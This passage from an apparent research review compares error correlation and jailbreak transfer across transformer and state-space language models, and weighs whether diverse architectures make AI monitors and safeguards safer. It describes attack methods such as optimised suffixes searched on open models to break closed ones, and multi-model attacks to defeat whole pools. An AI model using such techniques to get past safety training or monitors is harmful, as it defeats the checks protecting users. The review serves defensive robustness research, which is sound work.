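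where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. CAPA then uses the same formula as error consistency. For example, suppose two models give the right answer an average probability of 70% on four-option questions. Their chance agreement is $0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52$. If their observed agreement is 0.64, their CAPA is $0.12/0.48 = 0.25$.

In a survey of 130 models, more accurate models were more similar to one another, as measured by CAPA. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group, to keep modified copies of one model from skewing the result. The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models than for base models, possibly because developers used similar instruction data. Similarity was almost the same on easy and hard questions, so question difficulty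 is less likely to explain the trend.

They then compared a Mamba model and a transformer from the Falcon3 family, each with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows how similar each was to two transformers from other developers.

| Outside model | CAPA with Falcon3 Mamba | CAPA with Falcon3 transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0167 | 0.0422 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, base | 0.0105 | 0.0235 |
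| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.0665 | 0.1730 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, instruction-tuned | 0.0582 | 0.1584 |

The CAPA between the two Falcon3 models was 0.0619 for the base versions and 0.1111 after instruction tuning. The Mamba model was more similar to the other Falcon3 model than to Llama or Mistral. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, and that switching to Mamba may not be enough to make models more diverse.

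Architecture also seems to matter in these results. In every row, the Mamba model is less than half as similar to the outside model as the Falcon3 transformer is. After instruction tuning, the Falcon3 transformer was more similar to Llama and Mistral than to its own developer's Mamba model. This fits the hallucination tests by Huang and colleagues, in which an earlier pair, Falcon-Mamba and Falcon, did well on different tasks.

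Accuracy could explain some of the difference. Goel and colleagues chose outside models with accuracies close to the Mamba model's, but the Falcon3 transformer was more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' list, which comes from the same leaderboard, the instruction-tuned Falcon3 transformer scored 41%, Llama 3.1 8B 37% and the Mamba model 34%. More accurate models tend to be more similar to others, so the Falcon3 transformer might have scored higher on CAPA even if it had the same architecture as the Mamba model. The two Falcon3 models may also have been trained on different data, and one Mamba model can't represent all state-space models.

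Instruction tuning had a larger effect than architecture in this comparison. The instruction-tuned versions of both Falcon3 models were about four to seven times as similar to the outside models as the base versions were. Some of this increase could reflect greater confidence, because CAPA depends on the sizes of the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Two identical models that give four options 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% have an observed agreement of 28% on that question. If tuning raises the top option to 94% and lowers the others to 2% each, observed agreement rises to 88%, even though the top option is the same as before.

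### Predicting shared errors from ordinary writing

A model's developer and architecture are each a rough guide to which other models it will fail with. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared failures from the models' writing. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses per prompt from each model.

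To compare two responses, they compressed them separately and together. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of a response $x$, and $xy$ is the two responses joined, the distance between them is

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

Suppose two responses compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately, and to 1,600 bytes together. The distance is $(1{,}600 - 1{,}000)/1{,}200 = 0.5$. If they shared more patterns, they would compress to fewer bytes together, and the distance would be smaller.

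This distance also depends on how often each character occurs, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the bytes of each response in random order. They then subtracted the part of the original distance that was predictable from the shuffled text. The remainder reflects the order of the characters, including repeated phrases and the way a response is organized.

One study measured shared failures on ten benchmarks, with each model attempting every question five times. It counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of all pairs of attempts in which at least one of them was wrong. CAPA, another measure of model similarity, also counts agreement on right answers, but such agreement does no harm when one model is checking another.

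The correction for chance is better than assuming that models choose wrong answers at random. For each pair, it uses the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match. A wrong option that most models choose therefore doesn't count as a special connection between two of them. However, the correction doesn't fully account for difficulty because it uses each model's overall error rate. A question that is hard for every model can still make a pair look more connected than it is.

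After this correction, a score of 0 means a pair shares wrong answers no more often than expected, and 1 is the maximum. The average score was 0.167 for the fifth of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the fifth with the least similar. So even the pairs that wrote most differently shared more wrong answers than expected, on average.

Models that write more differently tend to share fewer failures, and this relationship is weak but fairly consistent. After accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between writing distance and shared failure was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. It was strongest, at −0.452, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Difference in meaning between two models' responses was a poor predictor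 on its own. After accounting for accuracy, its correlation with shared failure was −0.019, which could easily be due to chance.

The main analysis doesn't include architecture, so it can't show whether a state-space model would be more independent of the others. But the method requires only a model's responses, so researchers could use it on closed models and could add several Mamba models and hybrids to the 38 models. Tieman and Markou leave open whether a group of models chosen because they write differently would perform better together.

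### Judges, teachers and employers

Shared mistakes distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the answers of the most accurate model from each company to grade other models. This method overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever the grading model had given the same wrong answer.

Suppose a judge model gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 right and misses all 20 that the judge misses. If the two give the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20, the judge marks those 12 as correct and scores the weaker model at 72% instead of 60%.

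Goel and colleagues found the same kind of bias when nine judges scored written answers from 39 models. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them. After accounting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct, although the small model did worse on the multiple-choice version (41% compared with 51%). The bias also extended beyond a judge's own model family, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily remove it.

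In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had been less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The experiment doesn't prove that dissimilarity caused the greater improvement.

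In hiring, shared mistakes could lead many employers to reject the same people. Kim and colleagues used 20 models from five companies to score 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and simulated employers that interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview ($0.75^{20}$). When the employers used different language models, about 20% of applicants got none. If all the employers used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none.

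Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so this exclusion may not all be a mistake. Using different models still helped a great deal compared with using one. The simulation doesn't show whether different architectures would help more, because none of the 20 models is a known state-space model.

### Three architectures trained on the same text

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer with 160 million parameters, a Mamba model with 130 million, and a recurrent network called RWKV with 169 million. All three used the same tokenizer and the same training text in the same order. The researchers repeated the training with six random seeds, which set each model's starting values and the order of its training text.

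They then tested the models on about 78,000 words in sentences from the web that weren't in the training data. For each word, they recorded the log probability each model gave it. From the 80th of 4,000 training steps onward, these values correlated at 0.93 or higher across all the models, whether the models differed in seed or in architecture.

This is strong evidence that the three designs learn similar things about ordinary sentences. They also learned in a similar order. Their predictions first mostly followed how common each word is, then which words often follow the previous word, and then longer sequences. Michaelov and colleagues explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions with three simple factors: how common a word is, how often it follows the words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence.

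A high correlation between language models' predictions is easy to achieve, because any reasonable model gives "the" a high probability in many places and "xylophone" a low one almost everywhere. Suppose 93% of the variance in each model's predictions comes from patterns like these, which all the models learn, and the other 7% is specific to the model. The correlation between two models is then 0.93, even if the specific parts are independent. Mistakes on difficult questions may come mostly from that 7%.

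The correlation also reached 0.93 after only 2% of the training steps. At that stage a model has learned little more than which words are common and which often occur together, so the agreement can't be based on much knowledge of the world.

The test also couldn't show whether a transformer and a Mamba model make different mistakes with long documents, where these designs should differ most. Each word appeared in a single short sentence, which a state-space model can easily keep in its state. Earlier experiments found large differences when models had to retrieve details from a long phone book or copy a passage.

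The models were also small, and each was trained on only about 2.1 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for the original Pythia and Mamba models. Michaelov and colleagues included models with up to 12 billion parameters elsewhere in the study, but all of these were transformers.

A stronger test would use models that are good enough to answer benchmark questions and count the wrong answers they share. It would also need at least two training runs for each architecture, because even two transformers trained with different random seeds don't make exactly the same mistakes. If a transformer and a Mamba model shared as many wrong answers as two transformers trained on the same data, changing the architecture would vary the mistakes no more than retraining does. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are large enough for such a test, but training a second copy of each would be expensive.

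### Do they have the same features inside?

To explain their results, Kim and colleagues suggest that models might make similar mistakes because they represent text in similar ways. They cite findings that layers at similar depths in different language models have similar activations, and that one model's text embeddings can be translated into another's.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to compare models in more detail. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent the activations in a layer as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. One feature might become active for names of cities, another for the end of a quotation. Researchers can run two models on the same text and look for features in one that become active at the same places as features in the other.

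*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) made the first comparison of this kind between a transformer and a Mamba model, and found that most of their features were similar. A September 2026 study that used sparse autoencoders reported a correspondence of 99.98%.

The percentage of one model's features that have a match in another depends heavily on how similar two features must be to count as a match. Suppose researchers compare each feature of one model with 16,000 features of another at 1,000 places in a text, and keep the highest correlation. Even if all the features were random and unrelated, that correlation would typically be about 0.13. Nearly every feature would then seem to have a counterpart at a threshold of 0.1, but almost none would at 0.5. A match rate near 100% is therefore convincing only if the threshold is strict and unrelated features rarely pass it.

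The average strength of the matches is more informative than the share that passes a threshold. In an October 2026 study, Mamba pairs matched less well (0.230) than transformer pairs (0.388). This could mean Mamba models represent text less uniformly than transformers do. But the gap could also come from differences in training data, or from autoencoders that describe transformers better than they describe Mamba.

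Even two models with all the same features could make different mistakes. A transformer and a Mamba model might both have a feature that represents a certain person's name. But if the name appears only at the start of a long document, a question at the end about that person may activate the feature only in the transformer.

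## Does an attack on one model work on the others?

How often two language models make the same mistakes in ordinary use is a poor guide to whether an attack on one will work on the other. Suppose one request in a billion gets a dangerous answer from both. A benchmark would almost certainly not include it, and few users would ever send it. But an attacker can search for that request and then send it to both models as often as they like.

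An attacker with a copy of a model's weights can compute which small changes to an input make a harmful answer more likely, keep the best ones and repeat. This search is much faster than guessing. The weights of closed models are secret, so an attacker may search on an open model instead and hope that the result transfers (also works on the closed model).

### Transfer in older and newer models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open models to optimize suffixes, which are strings of text added to the end of a harmful request. The suffixes also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that suffixes made on the open model Vicuna raised a measure of harmful answers by around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

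Attacks still transfer between newer models, but the results vary a lot. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks, compares attacks created on four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7, and then tried on three open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The best attack, which exploits a model's tendency to continue an answer that has begun by agreeing, succeeded about 43% of the time on average. *SoK* also warns that attackers can use a strong model to prepare attacks on models with weaker safeguards.

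In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), attack suffixes optimized on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on an 8-billion-parameter model only 6% of the time on one benchmark and about 15% on another. More computation on the small model helped at first, then stopped helping.

*Snare* (2026) reports that attack suffixes almost never transferred between a model and its fine-tuned version, in either direction, even though the two had the same architecture, tokenizer and pre-training. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. However, *Snare* proposes a defense against suffix attacks, so ordinary fine-tuning may reduce transfer less.

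The three 2026 papers used different attacks and different tests of success, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. They also predate the flagship models of late 2026.

### Why an attack transfers

Gupta and colleagues separate attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal numbers. Suppose one network turns an input into two numbers $(a, b)$ and outputs the first. Another network stores the same numbers in the opposite order, $(b, a)$, and outputs the second. Both networks give the same answer to every input, so a change to the input that fools one must fool the other. But adding 1 to the first stored number changes only the first network's output.

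Language models behaved roughly as this example suggests. Gupta and colleagues optimized "soft prompts", lists of vectors inserted directly into a model in place of words. These broke the models they were made for but mostly failed on others. Text suffixes transferred much better in a test on 16 models that handle both text and images. Each suffix came from a search on two of the models, and its success rate on the other 14 ranged from 0% to 100%. The rate tended to be higher on models built on the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little difference.

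If two models compute nearly the same function, a text attack should work on both, even if one uses attention and the other a recurrent state. Michaelov and colleagues found that small transformers and Mamba models make very similar predictions about ordinary sentences. But an optimized attack suffix is often nothing like an ordinary sentence, and models that agree on normal text may respond to it differently.

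In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured how model similarity relates to jailbreak transfer in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. For each model, they also linked each of 10,000 harmless prompts to the 100 others that the model represents most similarly. The similarity score for two models is the number of links that both have, divided by the number that at least one has.

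No pair of very similar models had low transfer. Some dissimilar pairs had high transfer, but similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

These are only correlations, so Angell and colleagues also made models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. They trained one model, the student, on another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and added examples of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. In one case, training a Qwen model on answers from a larger Gemma model raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to sharing about 59 of each prompt's 100 neighbors instead of 44.

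In all three student-teacher pairs tested, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, even though the student had never seen the teacher answer a harmful request. The increases in transfer didn't closely track the increases in similarity, so the similarity score probably captures only part of what changed. But because the student's architecture stayed the same throughout, the results are still good evidence that training affects transfer.

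### How many attacks does it take to break a whole pool?

A transfer rate describes one attack on one other model. An attacker who wants to break many models can use several attacks, each of which works on some of them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose counting how many are necessary. For a pool of $M$ models and a target share $1-\delta$,

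$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{k^*}{M},$$

where $k^*$ is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together break at least that share of the pool. A low value means that a few inputs can break most of the models.

For example, suppose there are five models and an attacker has three inputs:

| Input | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | D, E |
| 3 | B, C, D |

Input 1 alone breaks 60% of the pool, so systemic robustness at that level is 1/5, or 0.2. Breaking all five models takes inputs 1 and 2, so systemic robustness for the whole pool is 0.4. If each model had needed its own input, it would be 1. The average attack success rate wouldn't show this difference, because an attacker could break every model in either case and the rate would be 100%.

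Attackers don't have a complete list of inputs, and even if they did, checking every combination would take too long. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy estimate. A program searches for one input that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest until it has broken enough of the pool.

The search can use more inputs than necessary. In the example, inputs 1 and 3 each break three models. If the search finds input 3 first, models A and E remain, and no single input breaks both. The search then needs three inputs in total and gives an estimate of 0.6 instead of 0.4.

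Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove that the greedy number is at most $1 + \ln(\tau)/\alpha$ times the true one, where $\tau$ is the number of models to break and $\alpha$ measures how close each search comes to the best possible input. For eight models and a perfect search ($\alpha = 1$), the greedy number could be up to 3.1 times the true one. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ for a real language model, so the error is unknown.

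The measure also depends on how weak the individual models are. If a model becomes easier to break, each input breaks at least as many models as before, so systemic robustness falls or stays the same. So a lower value is evidence of more shared flaws only if individual robustness hasn't fallen just as much.

### Experiments with digits

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested three pools of 20 small networks that recognize handwritten digits. In the first pool, the networks differed only in their random starting values. The second also varied the training data and settings. The third also varied the architecture, using 16 convolutional networks, which combine neighboring pixels, and four simpler ones. The third pool took the most attacks to fool, especially when they could change each pixel only slightly.

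The fairest comparison is between the second and third pools, because both varied data and training. That comparison suggests that architectural variety helps. But the third pool consisted mostly of convolutional networks, which were also more accurate and may have been harder to break individually. A pool of 20 identical convolutional networks would have been a useful control.

A second experiment kept the variety of architectures but trained all 20 networks on 240,000 new images labeled by the same teacher. Breaking 85% of the pool then took fewer distinct attacks, though attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before. The shared images may have mattered as much as the teacher, since a teacher with 99.5% accuracy gives nearly the same labels as a person would. Either way, the networks acquired common weaknesses despite their different architectures.

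### Distillation in language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared pools of language models before and after distillation. They trained the models first on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and then on reasoning attributed to Claude Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5 in parts of the paper). The pool of six had five Qwen models and one Llama, and the pool of eight had models from five developers. The table gives the mean number of suffixes the search needed for each harmful request. The half-pool numbers are the published averages multiplied by the size of the pool.

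| Pool and target | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, break all | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models, break half | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Eight models, break all | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models, break half | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Distillation from both teachers cut the number of suffixes needed to break every model by 47% in the smaller pool and 29% in the larger. DeepSeek-R1 had more effect on the larger pool and Opus on the smaller. Even before distillation, one or two suffixes were usually enough to break half of the six models.

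Weaker individual safeguards could explain part of the decline. Fine-tuning can damage safety training, and a model that answers the harmful request without a suffix still counts as broken. The six original models were also base models without safety training. Some may have avoided harmful answers at first because they were bad at following requests, and distillation could have made them better at following them.

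Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared the two effects in a third pool of ten small models. Systemic robustness at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. This suggests that the models came to share more weaknesses, although the two measures have different scales. The decline also appeared with other search methods, including one that rewrites the whole request instead of adding a suffix.

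None of these experiments tests a pure state-space model. The pool of eight includes granite-4.0-h-tiny, whose name suggests it is one of IBM's hybrid models, but the results don't show whether it resisted suffixes that broke the others. The other identifiable models appear to be transformers. The experiments can therefore show the effect of a common teacher, but not how much protection a different architecture would provide.

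### Attacks between recurrent models and transformers

There are very few direct tests of attack transfer between transformer and state-space language models. Le Mercier and colleagues tried their hidden-state attacks on both, but those attacks target the recurrence itself, so they reveal little about ordinary jailbreaks. Their best-matched pair, Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, is also unsuitable for testing jailbreaks, because the versions they used weren't fine-tuned, and a model that was never trained to refuse has no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome.

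The closest evidence comes from older models that sort text into categories. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues attacked 63 of them by replacing words with synonyms in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020). The table shows, for a set of news articles, how often an attack that fooled one type of model also fooled another. BERT and its relatives are transformers, and LSTMs are recurrent.

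| Attack made on | Fools LSTM | Fools convolutional network | Fools BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional network | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Yuan and colleagues found that attacks transferred best between models with the same type of architecture. But attacks developed against BERT fooled LSTMs almost twice as often as attacks developed against LSTMs fooled BERT. The researchers suggest that BERT was harder to fool because of its extensive pre-training and different tokenizer, neither of which is part of its architecture.

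The researchers also varied one feature at a time and compared the transfer rate with the rate between two copies of the same model trained from different starting values. With one of their attacks on the news articles, changing the tokenization lowered transfer by an average of 28.6 percentage points, and changing the architecture lowered it by 19.7. Tokenization had the larger effect for both attacks and both datasets they used. This matters for state-space models because they can use the same tokenizer as a transformer. Mamba, a state-space model, shares its tokenizer with Pythia, a transformer.

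*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) also reports transfer from a recurrent model to a transformer. Phrases made to fool an LSTM that classified movie reviews cut a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%. On another LSTM with the same architecture but different training data, the drop was 18% to 34%. The ranges overlap, so this result isn't evidence for either explanation over the other.

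### Evidence from image models

Researchers have compared architectures more thoroughly in image recognition. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and combine them with attention, while convolutional networks build up from neighboring pixels. An attacker changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice.

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured how often attacks made on one model fooled another, using images that both had originally classified correctly. Attacks made on one large convolutional network fooled a vision transformer only 5.7% to 15.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Attacks made on the transformer fooled the convolutional network 34.3% to 47.6% of the time. Attacks usually transferred more often between models of the same type, but those made on either of two convolutional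 networks from the same family fooled the other only about a quarter of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The strongest direct attacks fooled every model on every image, so the vision transformer was no safer when attacked directly.

A larger comparison suggests that architecture matters when the training data are the same. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) tested 69 ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy, none trained on extra data. Of 13 design features, the basic architecture had the most influence on transfer between two models. The way a network first processes the image mattered about as much as its normalization or the presence of attention. The experiment compared only design features, so it can't show whether different training data would have mattered more.

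Attackers can also adapt to a difference in architecture. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) found that attacks transfer better to convolutional networks if the search for them ignores part of the signal that comes through attention, which makes it rely less on details of the original transformer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports that attacks built on a vision transformer with a newer method succeeded against six convolutional networks 84.3% of the time on average, 33.4 percentage points above a standard attack. Low transfer in an early test may therefore mean only that the attack was poorly suited to transferring between architectures.

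Du, Li and Xu (2024) compared transformers with VMamba, a state-space model for images, in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*. An attack designed against the smallest VMamba lowered its accuracy from 82.2% to 28.3%, while attacks designed against Swin, a transformer of similar size, lowered VMamba's accuracy only to 73.9%. Attacks designed against VMamba lowered Swin's accuracy from 81.2% to 68.4%, while a direct attack on Swin lowered it to 7.3%.

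This looks like weak transfer, but the attacks could change each pixel by only 1/255 of its range, an eighth of what Hwang and colleagues allowed. Du and colleagues also didn't report transfer between two transformers under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether the change of architecture made it weak. Attacks from Swin affected VMamba more than attacks from other transformers did. Du and colleagues attribute this to a layout both models use, which processes an image at several scales. Models can evidently share important design features even when only one of them uses attention.

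The image results are only a rough guide to language models. An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with words, and image classifiers have no safety training to defeat. Results for convolutional networks also may not hold for state-space models.

### Architecture or shared training?

Current evidence favors shared training over shared architecture as the reason attacks transfer between language models. Angell and colleagues increased transfer by training one model on another's harmless answers, without changing either architecture. *Snare* reports that fine-tuning nearly eliminated transfer between two versions of the same model. The experiments on distilled pools also fit this explanation, though weaker safeguards in the individual models may account for some of the results.

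Almost no one has varied a language model's architecture while keeping the training the same, so the comparison may somewhat understate the effect of architecture. The image results suggest that changing the architecture would have some effect, at least against an attacker who hasn't adapted. A direct test would give two transformers and a Mamba model the same pre-training and safety training, then optimize attacks on one transformer. If the attacks worked as often on the Mamba model as on the other transformer, changing the architecture would offer no extra protection against them.

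Even if Mamba resisted those attacks, an attacker could search for inputs that work on both designs. Yuan and colleagues found that attacks developed against a small group of different models transferred much better than attacks developed against one. An attacker could include Mamba in such a group, since anyone can download an open Mamba model.

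## Would using several architectures make AI systems safer?

Even if a state-space model resisted many of the attacks that work on transformers, adding one to a system wouldn't necessarily make the system safer. If harm occurs only when every model fails, a different model may stop something that a copy of an existing one would have let through. But if one failure is enough to cause harm, each new design may add another way for the system to fail.

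### When every safeguard must fail

Suppose a company has a second model, called a monitor, check each action that an AI agent proposes. A harmful action gets through only if the agent proposes it and the monitor misses it. If $n$ safeguards fail independently, each with probability $p$, the chance that all of them fail is $p^n$. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, because nine of the techniques then add nothing.

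Adding a safeguard that fails more often can therefore help more than adding one that fails less often, if its failures overlap less with those of the existing safeguard. If a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, adding a copy that misses the same ones leaves the combined miss rate at 10%. Adding an independent monitor that misses 20% reduces it to 2%. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prioritize techniques that fail in unusual ways, even if they fail more often. They are writing about methods for aligning AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to architectures.

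Adding monitors increases false alarms. If any monitor can block an action, three independent monitors that each flag 2% of harmless actions will together block 5.9% of them. A company that finds this too annoying may switch some monitors off.

### When one failure is enough

Now suppose five laboratories each deploy a powerful model, and a serious failure of any one could do great harm. The chance of at least one failure is

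$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If five laboratories each deploy a different model, and each model independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 4.9%. If all five deploy the same model, and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 1%.

Five different models and five identical ones have the same expected number of failures, 0.05, but the different models usually fail one at a time, while the identical ones all fail together. If a single failure would be irreversible, the different models are riskier. The identical models are riskier if people could cope with one failure by switching to another model but couldn't cope with five at once.

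Whether a variety of architectures helps an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to misuse any one of five models can pick the weakest, while someone who wants to disable all five may need several different attacks.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Long before language models, software engineers addressed this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses whatever output most of the programs agree on. Some systems instead switch to a safe state when the programs disagree. For example, Swedish State Railways ran two signaling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the lights red whenever their results differed. Neither arrangement helps if the programs make the same mistake at the same time.

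*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported how often this happens. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project with one another, and Knight and Leveson accepted only programs that passed 200 tests.

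They then ran each program on a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 of those cases. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so having students from different universities didn't prevent shared mistakes.

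*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that a majority vote among three of the programs was still, on average, about ten times as reliable as one program, although some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs. In another experiment, with professional programmers, a second version caught about 70% of the failures of the first.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the 1986 experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements. The original paper had made a fairly limited claim, saying that the result might not extend to other programs and that N-version programming could still work but might be less reliable than the theory predicted.

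### Why independent work leads to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already offered an explanation. Some inputs are harder than others, so programs tend to fail on the same ones even if their authors never communicate. Let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of input $x$, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two independently written programs both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

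$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where $p$ is the average difficulty. The variance can't be negative, so two such programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.41 on the other 10%. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs, but the formula gives 1.7%, almost seven times as many. The correlation between their failures is about 0.3. Adding a third program reduces the chance that all fail to 0.7%, less than a threefold improvement, whereas an independent one would reduce it by a factor of 20. This is because when two programs have failed, the input is almost certainly from the harder 10%, on which the third has a 41% chance of failing too.

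AI systems have this problem too, since an ambiguous request or a very long document may be hard for every model. An attacker can make failures more frequent by sending only hard inputs. In the example, each program would then fail 41% of the time, and two would fail together 17% of the time. Language models may do worse than the formula predicts, because it assumes that developers work independently, but in practice they share much of their training data.

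Testing can't easily show that joint failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 4,600 requests in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one request in a thousand. By the same calculation, showing a rate of no more than one in a million would take about 4.6 million requests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when the required reliability is extremely high.

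### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance that both programs fail becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If one method does badly mainly where the other does well, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion from a model of redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

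The best theoretical argument for combining architectures is that they may find different inputs hard. Suppose a transformer and a state-space model each have a difficulty, or probability of failure, of 0.41 on a tenth of inputs and 0.01 on the rest. If they find the same inputs hard, they fail together on 1.7% of all inputs. If half of the hard inputs are the same, this falls to 0.9%, and if none are, to 0.09%, which is below the 0.25% for independent failures. Transformers can lose a detail through dilution and state-space models can forget it, so their hard inputs plausibly overlap only in part. But joint failures are rarer than independent ones only if the covariance between the two difficulties is negative, which would be difficult to prove in practice. Littlewood and colleagues say a negative covariance appeared in one rather contrived experiment, in which researchers planted errors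 in the programs, but the covariance in Knight and Leveson's data was positive.

An unusual model can also be too weak to help. Suppose a model fails on 45% of the inputs that are hard for the transformer and on 10% of the others. Although two thirds of its failures are then on inputs that are easy for the transformer, both models fail on 1.9% of inputs, compared with 1.7% for two separately developed transformers. A pure state-space model could have this problem as a monitor for long documents, because it is worse than a transformer at retrieving details.

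Littlewood and colleagues also point out that diversity can make a majority vote worse. Suppose 3% of harmful requests are hard to recognize, and they fall into three equal groups. Model A misses groups 1 and 2, model B misses 2 and 3, and model C misses 1 and 3. Three copies of A would let through 2% of harmful requests. A panel of A, B and C would let through 3%, because every hard request gets past two of the three models. If one model flagging a request were enough to block it, the same panel would catch every hard request.

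### The argument over Windows

The best-known debate about monoculture in computing concerned Microsoft. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk because one attack could hit most of the world's computers. Windley's *The Cost of Principle* (2003) quotes their conclusion: "The goal must be to break the monoculture." Geer says in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that they didn't invent the term, and suggests that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest probably used it first, in 1997.

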